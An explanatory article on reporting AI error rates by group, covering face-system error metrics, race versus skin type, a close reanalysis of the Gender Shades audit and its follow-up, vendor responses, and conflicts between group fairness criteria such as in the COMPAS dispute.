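# Reporting AI error rates by race and phenotype: how audits are done and how the choice of categories shapes the result

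## What it means to report an AI system's errors group by group

A disaggregated evaluation is a test of an AI system that reports performance separately for each group instead of giving one figure for everybody. The groups may be races, sexes or age bands. They may also combine two or more attributes, such as darker-skinned women, and researchers call these intersectional groups. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) points out that the groups need not be demographic, so an evaluator can also group people by whether they wear glasses.

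Reporting errors group by group reveals differences that an overall error rate can hide. Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 people. The error rate is 2% for 900 of them, which makes 18 errors, and 20% for the other 100, which makes 20 errors. The overall error rate is 3.8%, which doesn't show that a tenth of the people account for more than half of the errors. The overall rate also depends on who is in the test. If the developer had tested 500 people from each group, the same system's overall error rate would have been 11%. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case, in which a system is right about all 90 members of one group, wrong about all 10 members of another, and 90% accurate overall.

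*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) formally defines the task as estimating one performance measure for every group in a population. The standard method splits the test data by group and computes the measure on each part. The estimates are less certain for small groups. Twenty errors among 100 people are compatible with a true error rate from about 13% to 29%, while 18 errors among 900 give a range of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. The gap in the example is therefore real, but its size is uncertain.

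Medicine reported results by group before computing did. Barocas and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be reported by race, gender and age. In AI, researchers have used the same method to show that five commercial speech recognition systems made many more word errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, and that six object recognition systems did worse on household items from poorer countries. Face systems drew the most attention, largely because of Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial gender classifiers.

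Many people call such a test an audit, particularly when outsiders run it. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed roles and expectations, and it covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. In the looser sense that is still common, an audit is a structured test of an AI system, run by its maker or by outsiders, that aims to hold someone accountable for the results.

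### What face systems do, and who bears their mistakes

"Facial recognition" can refer to several different tasks, and a result for one does not carry over to the others. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a large study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that writers had widely cited two studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition algorithms, which neither study had tested.

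Face detection is the first step, in which the software determines whether an image contains a face, and where. If it misses the face, no later step can work, so a door stays shut or a shop's customer counter skips a visitor. These failures harm the person missed, and auditors easily overlook them because many test sets contain only photographs in which a detector has already found a face. Barocas and colleagues add that poor lighting hurts detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would not reveal that difference either.

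Classification assigns a face to a category, such as a gender or an emotion, while estimation produces a number, such as an age. Both work from a single photograph, and an error usually harms the person in it, but it can also harm others. For example, the UK government plans to estimate the ages of young asylum seekers who arrive without documents, according to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026). If officials mistake a child for an adult, the child could lose safeguarding protections. Mistaking an adult for a child could endanger the children housed with that adult, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) reports that the Home Office's own tests showed worse performance for some groups, notably Africans. To know who would be harmed by those errors, a reader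 would also need to know whether the estimated ages were too high or too low.

Verification asks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone compares its owner's stored face with the one in front of it. The software turns each image into a list of numbers, compares the lists and produces a similarity score. It reports a match if the score reaches a cut-off called the match threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and it locks out a legitimate user, who can usually try again. A false positive matches two different people, which lets an impostor in and harms whoever relied on the lock.

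In a search, also called identification, the software compares one face with every face in a database. One of the two main ways police use it is live recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a British test of one such product, distinguishes three groups of people with something at stake. Someone who is not on the list may face a false alert and a conversation with an officer. Someone on the list who walks past may be more or less likely to trigger an alert than others on it. Someone on the list who is elsewhere may be logged as present because a stranger triggered the alert.

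Retrospective recognition starts from a photograph of an unknown suspect and looks for that face among stored images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the UK's Police National Database, points out that a false match directly affects the person in the database whose picture comes up, not the unknown person in the photograph.

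A false face recognition match can lead to a wrongful arrest. In Kentucky, police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, holding that an uncorroborated face match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail is also suing over a false match (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. These cases show that the harm happens, but not how often it happens to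 each group, because that requires a count of all searches as well as the bad ones.

The effect of a false negative in a face search depends on what the search is for. If the police are checking for visa fraud, a miss helps the fraudster and harms the agency. If an office opens its door to any enrolled face, a miss shuts out an employee. A higher false negative rate can therefore benefit a group in one deployment and harm it in another.

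### Counting the errors

An invented example helps define the error rates. A camera checks passers-by against a watchlist of 100 people. All 100 walk past, and so do 10,000 people who are not on the list. Whenever a listed person triggers an alert, the alert names the right person.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not on the watchlist | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |
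| Total | 120 | 9,980 | 10,100 |

The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of listed people for whom the system gives a correct alert (90 of 100, or 90%). The false negative rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of unlisted people who set off an alert (30 of 10,000, or 0.3%). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct (90 of 120, or 75%). An officer who acts on these alerts will approach the wrong person one time in four, even though the false positive rate is only 0.3%.

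For searches, specialists use the terms true positive identification rate (TPIR) and false positive identification rate (FPIR). TPIR is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. FPIR is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold. In the table these are 90% and 0.3%. Definitions vary slightly in practice. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance for British forces, treats "false alert rate" as another name for FPIR but divides by everyone who passes the camera, which here gives 30 out of 10,100. The difference hardly matters here because so few people in the crowd are listed.

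Verification has its own measure, the false match rate (FMR): the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. A search involves many comparisons, so a tiny FMR can produce a large FPIR. If a search amounts to N independent comparisons, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running comparison of algorithms, sets the threshold for its false positive tests at an overall FMR of 0.00003. At that rate, the formula gives the 0.3% in the table for a watchlist of 100 faces and 26% for a watchlist of 10,000. NIST warns that some search algorithms do not work this way, so testers have to measure those algorithms' FPIR directly.

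An FPIR is therefore hard to interpret without the database size and the threshold. In its 2026 test, the National Physical Laboratory reported a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of about 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55 on that product's scale. The estimated FPIR was a tenth as high for a watchlist a tenth as long. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. Some investigators apply no threshold and have the software return a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50, for every search. The FPIR is then always 100%, and the result depends on the people who review the candidates.

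To disaggregate error rates, an auditor makes the same table for each group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 unlisted passers-by are Black and that they account for 24 of the 30 false alerts. Their FPIR is 1.2%, which is 16 times the 0.075% rate for the other 8,000 people. A ratio of that size is plausible, since Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, though not for every algorithm.

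In retrospective searches, a group's FPIR is calculated from searches that use photos of its members, but the harm falls on the people wrongly returned as candidates. These people often belong to the same group as the person in the search photo, because false matches arise mostly between people who look alike. Because they sometimes don't, an auditor worried about wrongful arrests should also count how many of the returned candidates come from each group.

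Unlike the other rates, precision depends on how many listed people are in the crowd. If only 10 of them had walked past, the camera would have produced about 9 correct alerts and the same 30 false ones, and precision would have dropped from 75% to 23% with no change in the software. Two groups can therefore have identical true and false positive rates but different precision because one has more members on the list. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, prove a more general result about systems that predict outcomes such as illness. When groups differ, even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally across them, so equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. A gap shows that performance differs between groups, but whether some rate ought to be equal across them,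 as group fairness criteria require, is a separate question.

### Race, ethnicity and phenotype

Reporting errors by group assumes that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Race sorts people into a small number of groups by supposed common descent, which others usually infer from appearance. Scholars call race socially constructed because people drew the lines between the groups, and drew them differently in different places and periods. No measurement of the body can determine someone's race, and a person who counts as white in Brazil may not count as white in the United States. Race still has real consequences for income, housing and liberty, because employers, landlords and police officers act on the categories. Barocas and colleagues note that racial categories are unstable and contested, and that some of the most disadvantaged groups in society are racial groups.

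Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language, religion or family origin. Official forms tend to blur it with race. The London police codes that the National Physical Laboratory used in both tests record "self-defined ethnicity", but their headings mix colour, continent and nationality. One heading is "Black or Black British", with Caribbean and African beneath it, and another is "Asian or Asian British", with Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi beneath it.

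Phenotype means a person's visible physical traits, such as skin colour, hair texture or the shape of the eyes, nose and lips. A camera records these traits, along with the lighting and the pose, but not a person's ancestry or how they describe themselves. Phenotype overlaps with race, but people of any one race have a wide range of skin tones, and people of different races can have the same tone. An audit that reports the error rate for Black people has therefore not reported the error rate for people with dark skin, and vice versa.

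### The decisions an auditor makes

A city council might hire an auditor to examine the watchlist camera. Barocas and colleagues list many design choices for such work, but a few decisions largely determine the result, and the early ones limit the later ones.

The auditor first has to settle the purpose of the audit. Showing that a gap exists is easier than finding out why, and a council deciding whether to switch off a facial recognition camera needs different evidence from an engineer trying to fix it. The auditor then has to decide which aspect of race to measure. Visible traits may matter most if the worry is that the software confuses similar faces. If the worry is that the camera adds to the burden on a community the police already stop too often, the race people give for themselves, or the race an officer sees, is more relevant. Finally, the auditor has to get the labels by asking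 the people concerned, hiring annotators to judge photographs, or using official records, and these sources will not always agree about the same person.

Once the labels are assigned, the auditor decides how many groups to use, where their boundaries lie, and whether to split them further by gender or age. Each split leaves fewer people in each group from which to calculate a rate. The auditor then chooses which error rate to report and at what threshold. The false alert rate matters to passers-by, the miss rate to the police, and precision to the officer who has to decide whether to stop someone.

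If error rates differ between groups, the difference needs an explanation. Underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people and too few faces of one group in the training data can both produce a gap, and they require different fixes. An auditor who didn't record the lighting will struggle to tell the two causes apart. The auditor must then decide whether to publish the counts or only the percentages, how much to disclose about the people in the test, and whether to show the vendor the results before the public sees them.

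## The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, began this work after face detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. On the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page, she describes running her profile picture through several facial analysis demonstrations. Two found no face and two got her gender wrong. She wanted to know whether the errors were specific to her face or would affect a larger group of people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and one of the products was Microsoft's.

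Earlier research had not settled the matter. In a 2015 NIST evaluation, nine gender classifiers did 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points worse on women than on men. NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Farinella and Dugelay concluded that ethnicity made no difference, but they had sorted everyone into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", and averaging over groups that broad can hide large differences within them.

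### Why skin type and not race

Buolamwini and Gebru accept race labels for some audits, such as those of software that predicts reoffending from criminal records. They reject them for photographs because a test set of lighter-skinned Black Americans would reveal little about how well software works on darker-skinned ones, and because racial categories are unstable, which makes them hard to use for a test set drawn from six countries. In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Buolamwini (2017) illustrates this instability with the case of Sandra Laing, whom the apartheid government classed as "coloured" because of her hair and skin although her parents were Afrikaners.

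They chose skin type over other visible traits because default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better, and an underexposed face gives the software less information. That is a good reason to measure skin type, but not a reason to treat it as the only trait that matters. The paper also mentions the shape of the eyes and nose. The thesis shows people from the United States, India, Peru and the Philippines who could all share one skin type but whose faces otherwise have little in common.

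### Building the benchmark

Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled two existing test sets by skin type. IJB-A was a US government benchmark whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity. Of its 500 people, 79.6% were lighter-skinned and 22 were darker-skinned women, so one error would have changed that group's error rate by 4.5 percentage points. In Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classifiers, 86.2% of the 2,194 people they could label were lighter-skinned.

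They therefore made their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The portraits are public, and the sitters' names are known. Buolamwini and Gebru picked countries that ranked high for women's share of seats to get enough women, and took three from Africa and three from northern Europe to get a range of skin types. South Africa supplied 437 people, Sweden 349, Finland 197, Senegal 149, Rwanda 75 and Iceland 63. Official portraits are an easy test because the sitters cooperate and mostly face the camera in steady light. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

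Three annotators, including the authors, labelled each politician's portrait by gender and by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The scale describes how skin responds to the sun, so it measures colour only roughly. A board-certified surgical dermatologist then provided the definitive skin labels. The gender labels came from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They reflect how others perceive the politicians and use the same two categories as the software.

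For the analysis, Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". Someone judging skin type from a photograph can easily be off by one, but after merging, such an error matters only between types III and IV. Few of the politicians were near that border. The thesis, which used earlier labels by an annotator without dermatological training, put 163 people in type III and only 54 in type IV. Types V and VI held 542 of its 596 darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the countries so that the two groups would be far apart in skin type. As a result, "darker" here mostly means very dark, and the results provide little evidence about people of type IV.

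### What the classifiers got wrong

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems did better on their own populations. The table gives the error rates they published. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

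| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. An error rate above a third is poor for a product on sale, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time. Only IBM's product gave a confidence score with each answer. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women.

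The Face++ results show why Gender Shades crossed skin type with gender. By skin type alone, the error rate was 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, so an auditor who stopped there would have reported that Face++ performed poorly on dark skin. But the 16.5% averages a rate of 0.7% for darker-skinned men, the lowest of the four groups, and 34.5% for darker-skinned women, the highest. By gender alone, the rates were 21.3% for women and 0.7% for men, which hides the large difference between darker- and lighter-skinned women. IBM's product, by contrast, had a higher error rate for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned women, so skin type mattered for both sexes.

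The 6.0% error rate given for Face++ on lighter-skinned women doesn't fit the rest of its row. It would mean about 18 errors among the women and, with 3 among the men, 21 errors in 681 lighter faces, or 3.1%. The paper gives 4.7% for lighter faces, which is 32 errors. About 29 of those must be among women, which makes their error rate about 9.8%. The thesis gives 9.86%.

Face++'s 0.7% error rate for darker-skinned men seems to exclude men whose faces it never detected. The thesis reports 0.69% for this group, which fits 2 errors among 290 men, but its benchmark included 315. Face++ therefore apparently missed the faces of about 25 darker-skinned men but at most one or two of the 389 lighter-skinned men. If undetected faces count as failures, the error rate for darker-skinned men rises to 8.6%, and they are no longer the group that Face++ handled best.

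Microsoft's 6.0% error rate for darker-skinned men is also uncertain, because the thesis has 1.68%. New skin labels can't explain the change, because the rate for all men, which doesn't depend on those labels, also rose from 0.87% to 2.6%.

### The South African portraits

Comparing darker and lighter faces in this benchmark is nearly the same as comparing African and European politicians. Of the 589 darker-skinned politicians, 570 sat in African parliaments, and 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned ones sat in European parliaments. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, while those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. These differences in the photographs could have produced the gap in error rates.

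To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately. These had the most consistent pose and lighting, were comparable in resolution to the European ones, and showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to the rates in the whole benchmark. For lighter-skinned women, the paper reports 0% for all three. They concluded that differences between the parliaments' photographs do not fully account for the gap.

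The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because the South African subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women (6.2% of the subset). A classifier with a 5% error rate on this group would still label all 27 correctly about a quarter of the time, and zero errors in 27 are compatible with a true error rate of up to roughly 13%. For Face++, the 0% also conflicts with other figures in its row, which imply 2 errors among the 27, or 7%. The thesis, whose labels put 24 women in this group, reports one error.

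The gap for darker-skinned women remains despite these doubts. The South African subset included about 154 of them, and Microsoft's 23.8% error rate for this group is consistent with a true rate of roughly 18% to 31%, which is higher than any plausible rate for the lighter-skinned women.

The South African check removes differences between parliaments, but not the camera exposure problem that led Buolamwini and Gebru to choose skin type. They also acknowledge that darker skin may be associated with face shapes or styles of hair and dress that were rare in the training data.

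The thesis offers weak evidence that skin tone does not fully explain the errors. It counts 15 darker-skinned women in the Swedish and Finnish parliaments. Microsoft and Face++ labelled all 15 correctly, and IBM got two wrong. Face++ would have made about five errors at the rate it had for darker-skinned women in African parliaments. However, these women may have had skin near the border with the lighter group, since only about eight women in those parliaments still counted as darker-skinned after the dermatologist's labelling. Separating these causes requires experiments that change one feature of a face at a time.

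### What the columns measure

For each group, the paper prints a positive predictive value (PPV), a true positive rate (TPR) and an "error rate" defined as 1 − PPV. The PPV and TPR column headings appear to be swapped. Arithmetic shows that Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women is the share of women whom the software labelled male, as most readers have assumed. Under the paper's definition, it would be the share of faces labelled female that belonged to men.

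Women make up 44.6% of the benchmark. Suppose that Microsoft's software labelled 89.3% of women correctly, the figure printed as their PPV, and labelled 2.6% of men as women. The share of its "female" labels that were correct would then be

0.446 × 0.893 / (0.446 × 0.893 + 0.554 × 0.026) = 0.965.

The paper prints 96.5%, but as women's true positive rate. Because the benchmark has similar numbers of men and women, Microsoft's figures come out roughly right under either reading, so Face++ provides a stricter test. If its headings were correct, it would have recognised 98.9% of women and 85.1% of men, and the share of its "female" labels that were correct would be

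0.446 × 0.989 / (0.446 × 0.989 + 0.554 × 0.149) = 0.842.

The paper prints 78.7%. With the headings swapped, the calculation gives 98.9%, which matches the figure in the other column. Buolamwini's thesis confirms this reading. Its tables give the percentages of women and men that each product labelled female or male, and its error rates are the shares misclassified.

The paper's false positive rates are misleading, though the main finding is unaffected. Face++ labelled 0.7% of men as women and 21.3% of women as men. But the paper reports false positive rates for Face++ of 14.9% for women and 1.1% for men, and notes that the women's rate is more than 13 times the men's, so a reader could conclude that Face++ often mistook men for women. The 14.9% is the share of Face++'s "male" labels that went to women. The publisher's page for Buolamwini and Gebru shows no correction.

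### Testing the companies again

Buolamwini sent the results to the three companies in late December 2017, about two months before she presented the paper. Microsoft replied it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. IBM said it had spent nine months on a new version with different training data. Face++ had not answered by February 6, 2018, according to MIT Media Lab. Three days later the *New York Times* covered the study under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", although the study had not tested facial recognition or compared results by race.

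All three companies released new versions, IBM within 66 days of receiving the results and the other two after about 190. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original paper had not named. Amazon was selling its Rekognition product to police forces, and Kairos was a small company whose founder had publicly welcomed the first audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) presents the comparison. Its 2017 overall rates for Microsoft and Face++ are a tenth of a point below those in the original paper.

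| Company | Everyone, May 2017 | Everyone, Aug. 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, Aug. 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group for which their error rates had been highest. This improvement accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.3 percentage points by which Face++'s overall error rate fell. It did not require worse results for lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

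Buolamwini and Raji designed their study to examine the effect of public naming, but the evidence that naming caused the improvement is suggestive at best. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. IBM had begun work on its new version well before it saw the results. Three competitors all updated their products within about six months, which fits the idea that publicity pushed them, but an industry that was already improving quickly could have produced the same figures.

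The second test also reused the first test's portraits. The auditors had not given the benchmark to the companies, but the paper described it fully enough for anyone to rebuild it, and IBM tested its new version on a replica. A company could therefore have tuned its software to these politicians without improving it as much for other people. A fresh set of portraits, chosen in the same way, would have shown whether this had happened.

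### What the vendors claimed and disputed

Microsoft and IBM acknowledged the problem and published improvements. In June 2018, Microsoft announced that it had cut errors by a factor of up to 20 for people with darker skin and by a factor of nine for women, Biometric Update reported. The follow-up broadly supports this, finding that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of almost 14.

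IBM's claim that it had reduced its error rate nearly tenfold, reported in The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018), is harder to reconcile with the auditors' results. On its replica of the benchmark, IBM measured an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, down from the original 34.7%. Buolamwini and Raji measured 16.97%. The results differed because IBM counted only the answers in which its software had more than 99% confidence, while the auditors took the likelier label for every face the software found. IBM's figure is relevant to customers who would discard all the less confident answers, but the auditors' figure is the better guide for customers who use the software as it comes.

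Both companies attributed the problem mainly to training data, and IBM announced two new collections of face images, one with more than a million pictures and one with 36,000 spread equally across ethnicity, gender and age. A result in Buolamwini's thesis suggests that balance alone may not be enough. She also tested an academic classifier named after the Adience images, which include about as many lighter-skinned women as lighter-skinned men. It misclassified 31% of the lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

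Amazon rejected the findings, objecting mainly that the auditors had tested facial analysis, specifically gender classification, and presented the results as evidence about facial recognition. *Note to Press* (2019), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, agreed with Amazon and complained that nearly all the press coverage had confused the two. The objection is correct, and Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves called for separate tests of detection, verification and identification. But it doesn't show that Amazon's facial recognition was equally accurate for everyone, and NIST's tests later in 2019 found large gaps between groups in many companies' facial recognition algorithms. The objection also doesn't undermine the results for gender classification, a feature that Amazon sold.

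AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, also said that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and that it had significantly improved the software in November. The auditors ran their test in August and published in January. Their results could therefore have been accurate for the version they tested but out of date by publication, and customers would have needed a new test to find out.

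Amazon had run its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnicities. According to VentureBeat, it found "no difference" in accuracy between the ethnicities. The test was much larger than the auditors', but accuracy can be equal across ethnicities and still differ between lighter- and darker-skinned people. To rebut the auditors' finding directly, Amazon would have had to report the new version's errors by skin type and gender together.

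Amazon also complained that the auditors had not stated their confidence threshold. Raji and Buolamwini later explained that they had followed the original audit in taking the label with the higher score, which amounts to no extra threshold. The complaint was fair, because the IBM case shows how much a threshold can change the result.

### What became of the products and the portraits

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification from its Face API in 2023, along with features that guessed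 age and emotion. IBM and Microsoft thus not only reduced the error rates but also withdrew the feature that the audit had tested.

The Algorithmic Justice League no longer provides the benchmark's portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. For the paper's fifth anniversary, it announced the release of the three products' outputs from 2017. Other researchers can use these to recount the errors and check the published tables, but they can't relabel skin types or test newer products on the same faces without the portraits.

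## Describing differences or aiming at a fairness ideal

Gender Shades reported error rates for four groups without setting a rule for how close those rates had to be. Much research on algorithmic fairness, the branch of computer science that studies unfairness in automated decisions, starts from such a rule. The rule, called a group fairness criterion, requires some statistic of a system to be equal across groups, and developers can adjust a system until it passes. A system can rarely meet all such criteria at once. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast the two approaches and prefer the descriptive one for audits.

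### Four criteria

Suppose a tool predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A is a defendant's group, and Y is 1 if the defendant reoffends and 0 if not. The tool gives each defendant a score S and labels those with high scores "high-risk" (Ŷ = 1). P(X | Z) is the share of people with Z who also have X.

Demographic parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group high-risk, whatever those people go on to do:

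P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Equalized odds requires the same error rates in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 0 the equation compares false positive rates, and with y = 1 it compares true positive rates.

Equal opportunity requires the same equation to hold for only one value of y. In hiring, that value would normally mean "qualified". The criterion then requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance of selection, but does not restrict how often unqualified people are selected.

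Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s.

Calibration requires that if 30% of the defendants who score 4 in one group reoffend, 30% of those who score 4 in the other group do too. When the tool gives only two labels, calibration means that the high-risk label has the same precision in both groups and that people labeled low-risk reoffend at the same rate in both.

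The criteria can be applied to the watchlist camera if Y = 1 means that a passer-by is on the list and Ŷ = 1 means that the camera gives an alert. Equalized odds then requires the TPIR and the FPIR to be the same for every group, and calibration requires alerts to be equally reliable for every group. Demographic parity would require the camera to give alerts for the same share of each group. If a larger share of one group's passers-by were on the list, even a camera that made no mistakes would fail to meet demographic parity.

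### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) summarizes ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were more likely to receive a false high-risk score and white defendants a false low-risk one. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, reanalyzed the data and replied that a high score was about equally predictive for both groups.

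Both sides can be right about the same tool. Here is an invented example with two groups of 1,000 defendants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 500 | 250 |
| High-risk label and reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Low-risk label | 500 | 750 |
| Low-risk label and reoffend | 100 | 150 |
| All who reoffend | 400 | 300 |

The labels are calibrated, because in both groups 60% of the people labeled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low-risk. But of the 600 people in group A who do not reoffend, the tool labels 200 high-risk, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, it labels 100 out of 700 high-risk, or 14%. The false negative rate is higher in group B, where the tool gives a low-risk label to 50% of the people who reoffend, compared with 25% in group A.

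The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends, which is 40% in group A and 30% in group B. Call the base rate p, the precision PPV and the true positive rate TPR. In a group of N people, the tool correctly labels p × TPR × N of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

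FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The false positive rate is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33%, for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.5, or 14%, for group B. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a tool whose high-risk label is never wrong.

A developer could equalize the error rates instead. Suppose a second tool, in both groups, gives the high-risk label to 60% of the people who reoffend and 20% of those who don't. It labels 360 people in group A high-risk, of whom 240 reoffend, and 320 people in group B, of whom 180 reoffend. The label is now right 67% of the time in group A and 56% of the time in group B, so a judge who treats it the same way in every case detains people from group B on weaker evidence. To achieve demographic parity by labeling half of each group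 high-risk, the first tool would have to move 250 people in group B up from low risk. Only a fifth of them would reoffend, so the label's precision in group B would fall from 60% to 40%.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved general results of this kind. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, reject some readers' conclusion that fairness is therefore impossible. The people who run a tool control only its predictions, not the base rates, so the proofs show that one decision-maker cannot remove every difference at once. Fazelpour and Lipton also say the proofs confirm that the world is not ideal, which goes too far, because the arithmetic applies to any difference in base rates, including those that involve no injustice. For example, older patients have more heart disease than younger ones, so a hospital that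 compares a heart disease test's results across age groups will find the same conflict.

In the COMPAS case, there is good reason to doubt that the recorded base rates match actual rates of reoffending, because courts observe only arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where the police patrol. All the criteria except demographic parity are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct, so none of them can show whether the police arrested one group more readily for the same behaviour.

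The group labels were uncertain too. Hanna and colleagues asked one of ProPublica's reporters how Broward County had decided each defendant's race, and the reporter did not know. The two sides had argued over which statistic should be equal across racial groups without knowing how defendants had been assigned to those groups.

### The pragmatist argument

Hanna and three colleagues at Google wrote a paper mainly about how fairness researchers use racial categories. In one paragraph, they contrast group fairness definitions, which are "often employed as ideals to be met", with disaggregated analysis, which "operates at a descriptive level". They argue that an audit should begin from "a pragmatist understanding of differences" and ask which aspects of race are most salient for the technology under test. Their example is Gender Shades, which used skin type. They do not define "pragmatist" there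 or cite a pragmatist philosopher, so any fuller version of the argument is partly a reconstruction.

Swapping a and b in any of the formulas above leaves the result unchanged. Elsewhere in their paper, Hanna and colleagues object that this symmetry makes racial groups interchangeable and leaves out the hierarchy between them. They draw on the education researchers Gloria Ladson-Billings and William Tate, who criticized the assumption that all differences are "analogous and equivalent". A criterion with this symmetry treats everyone the same inside the algorithm, although people are treated unequally outside it.

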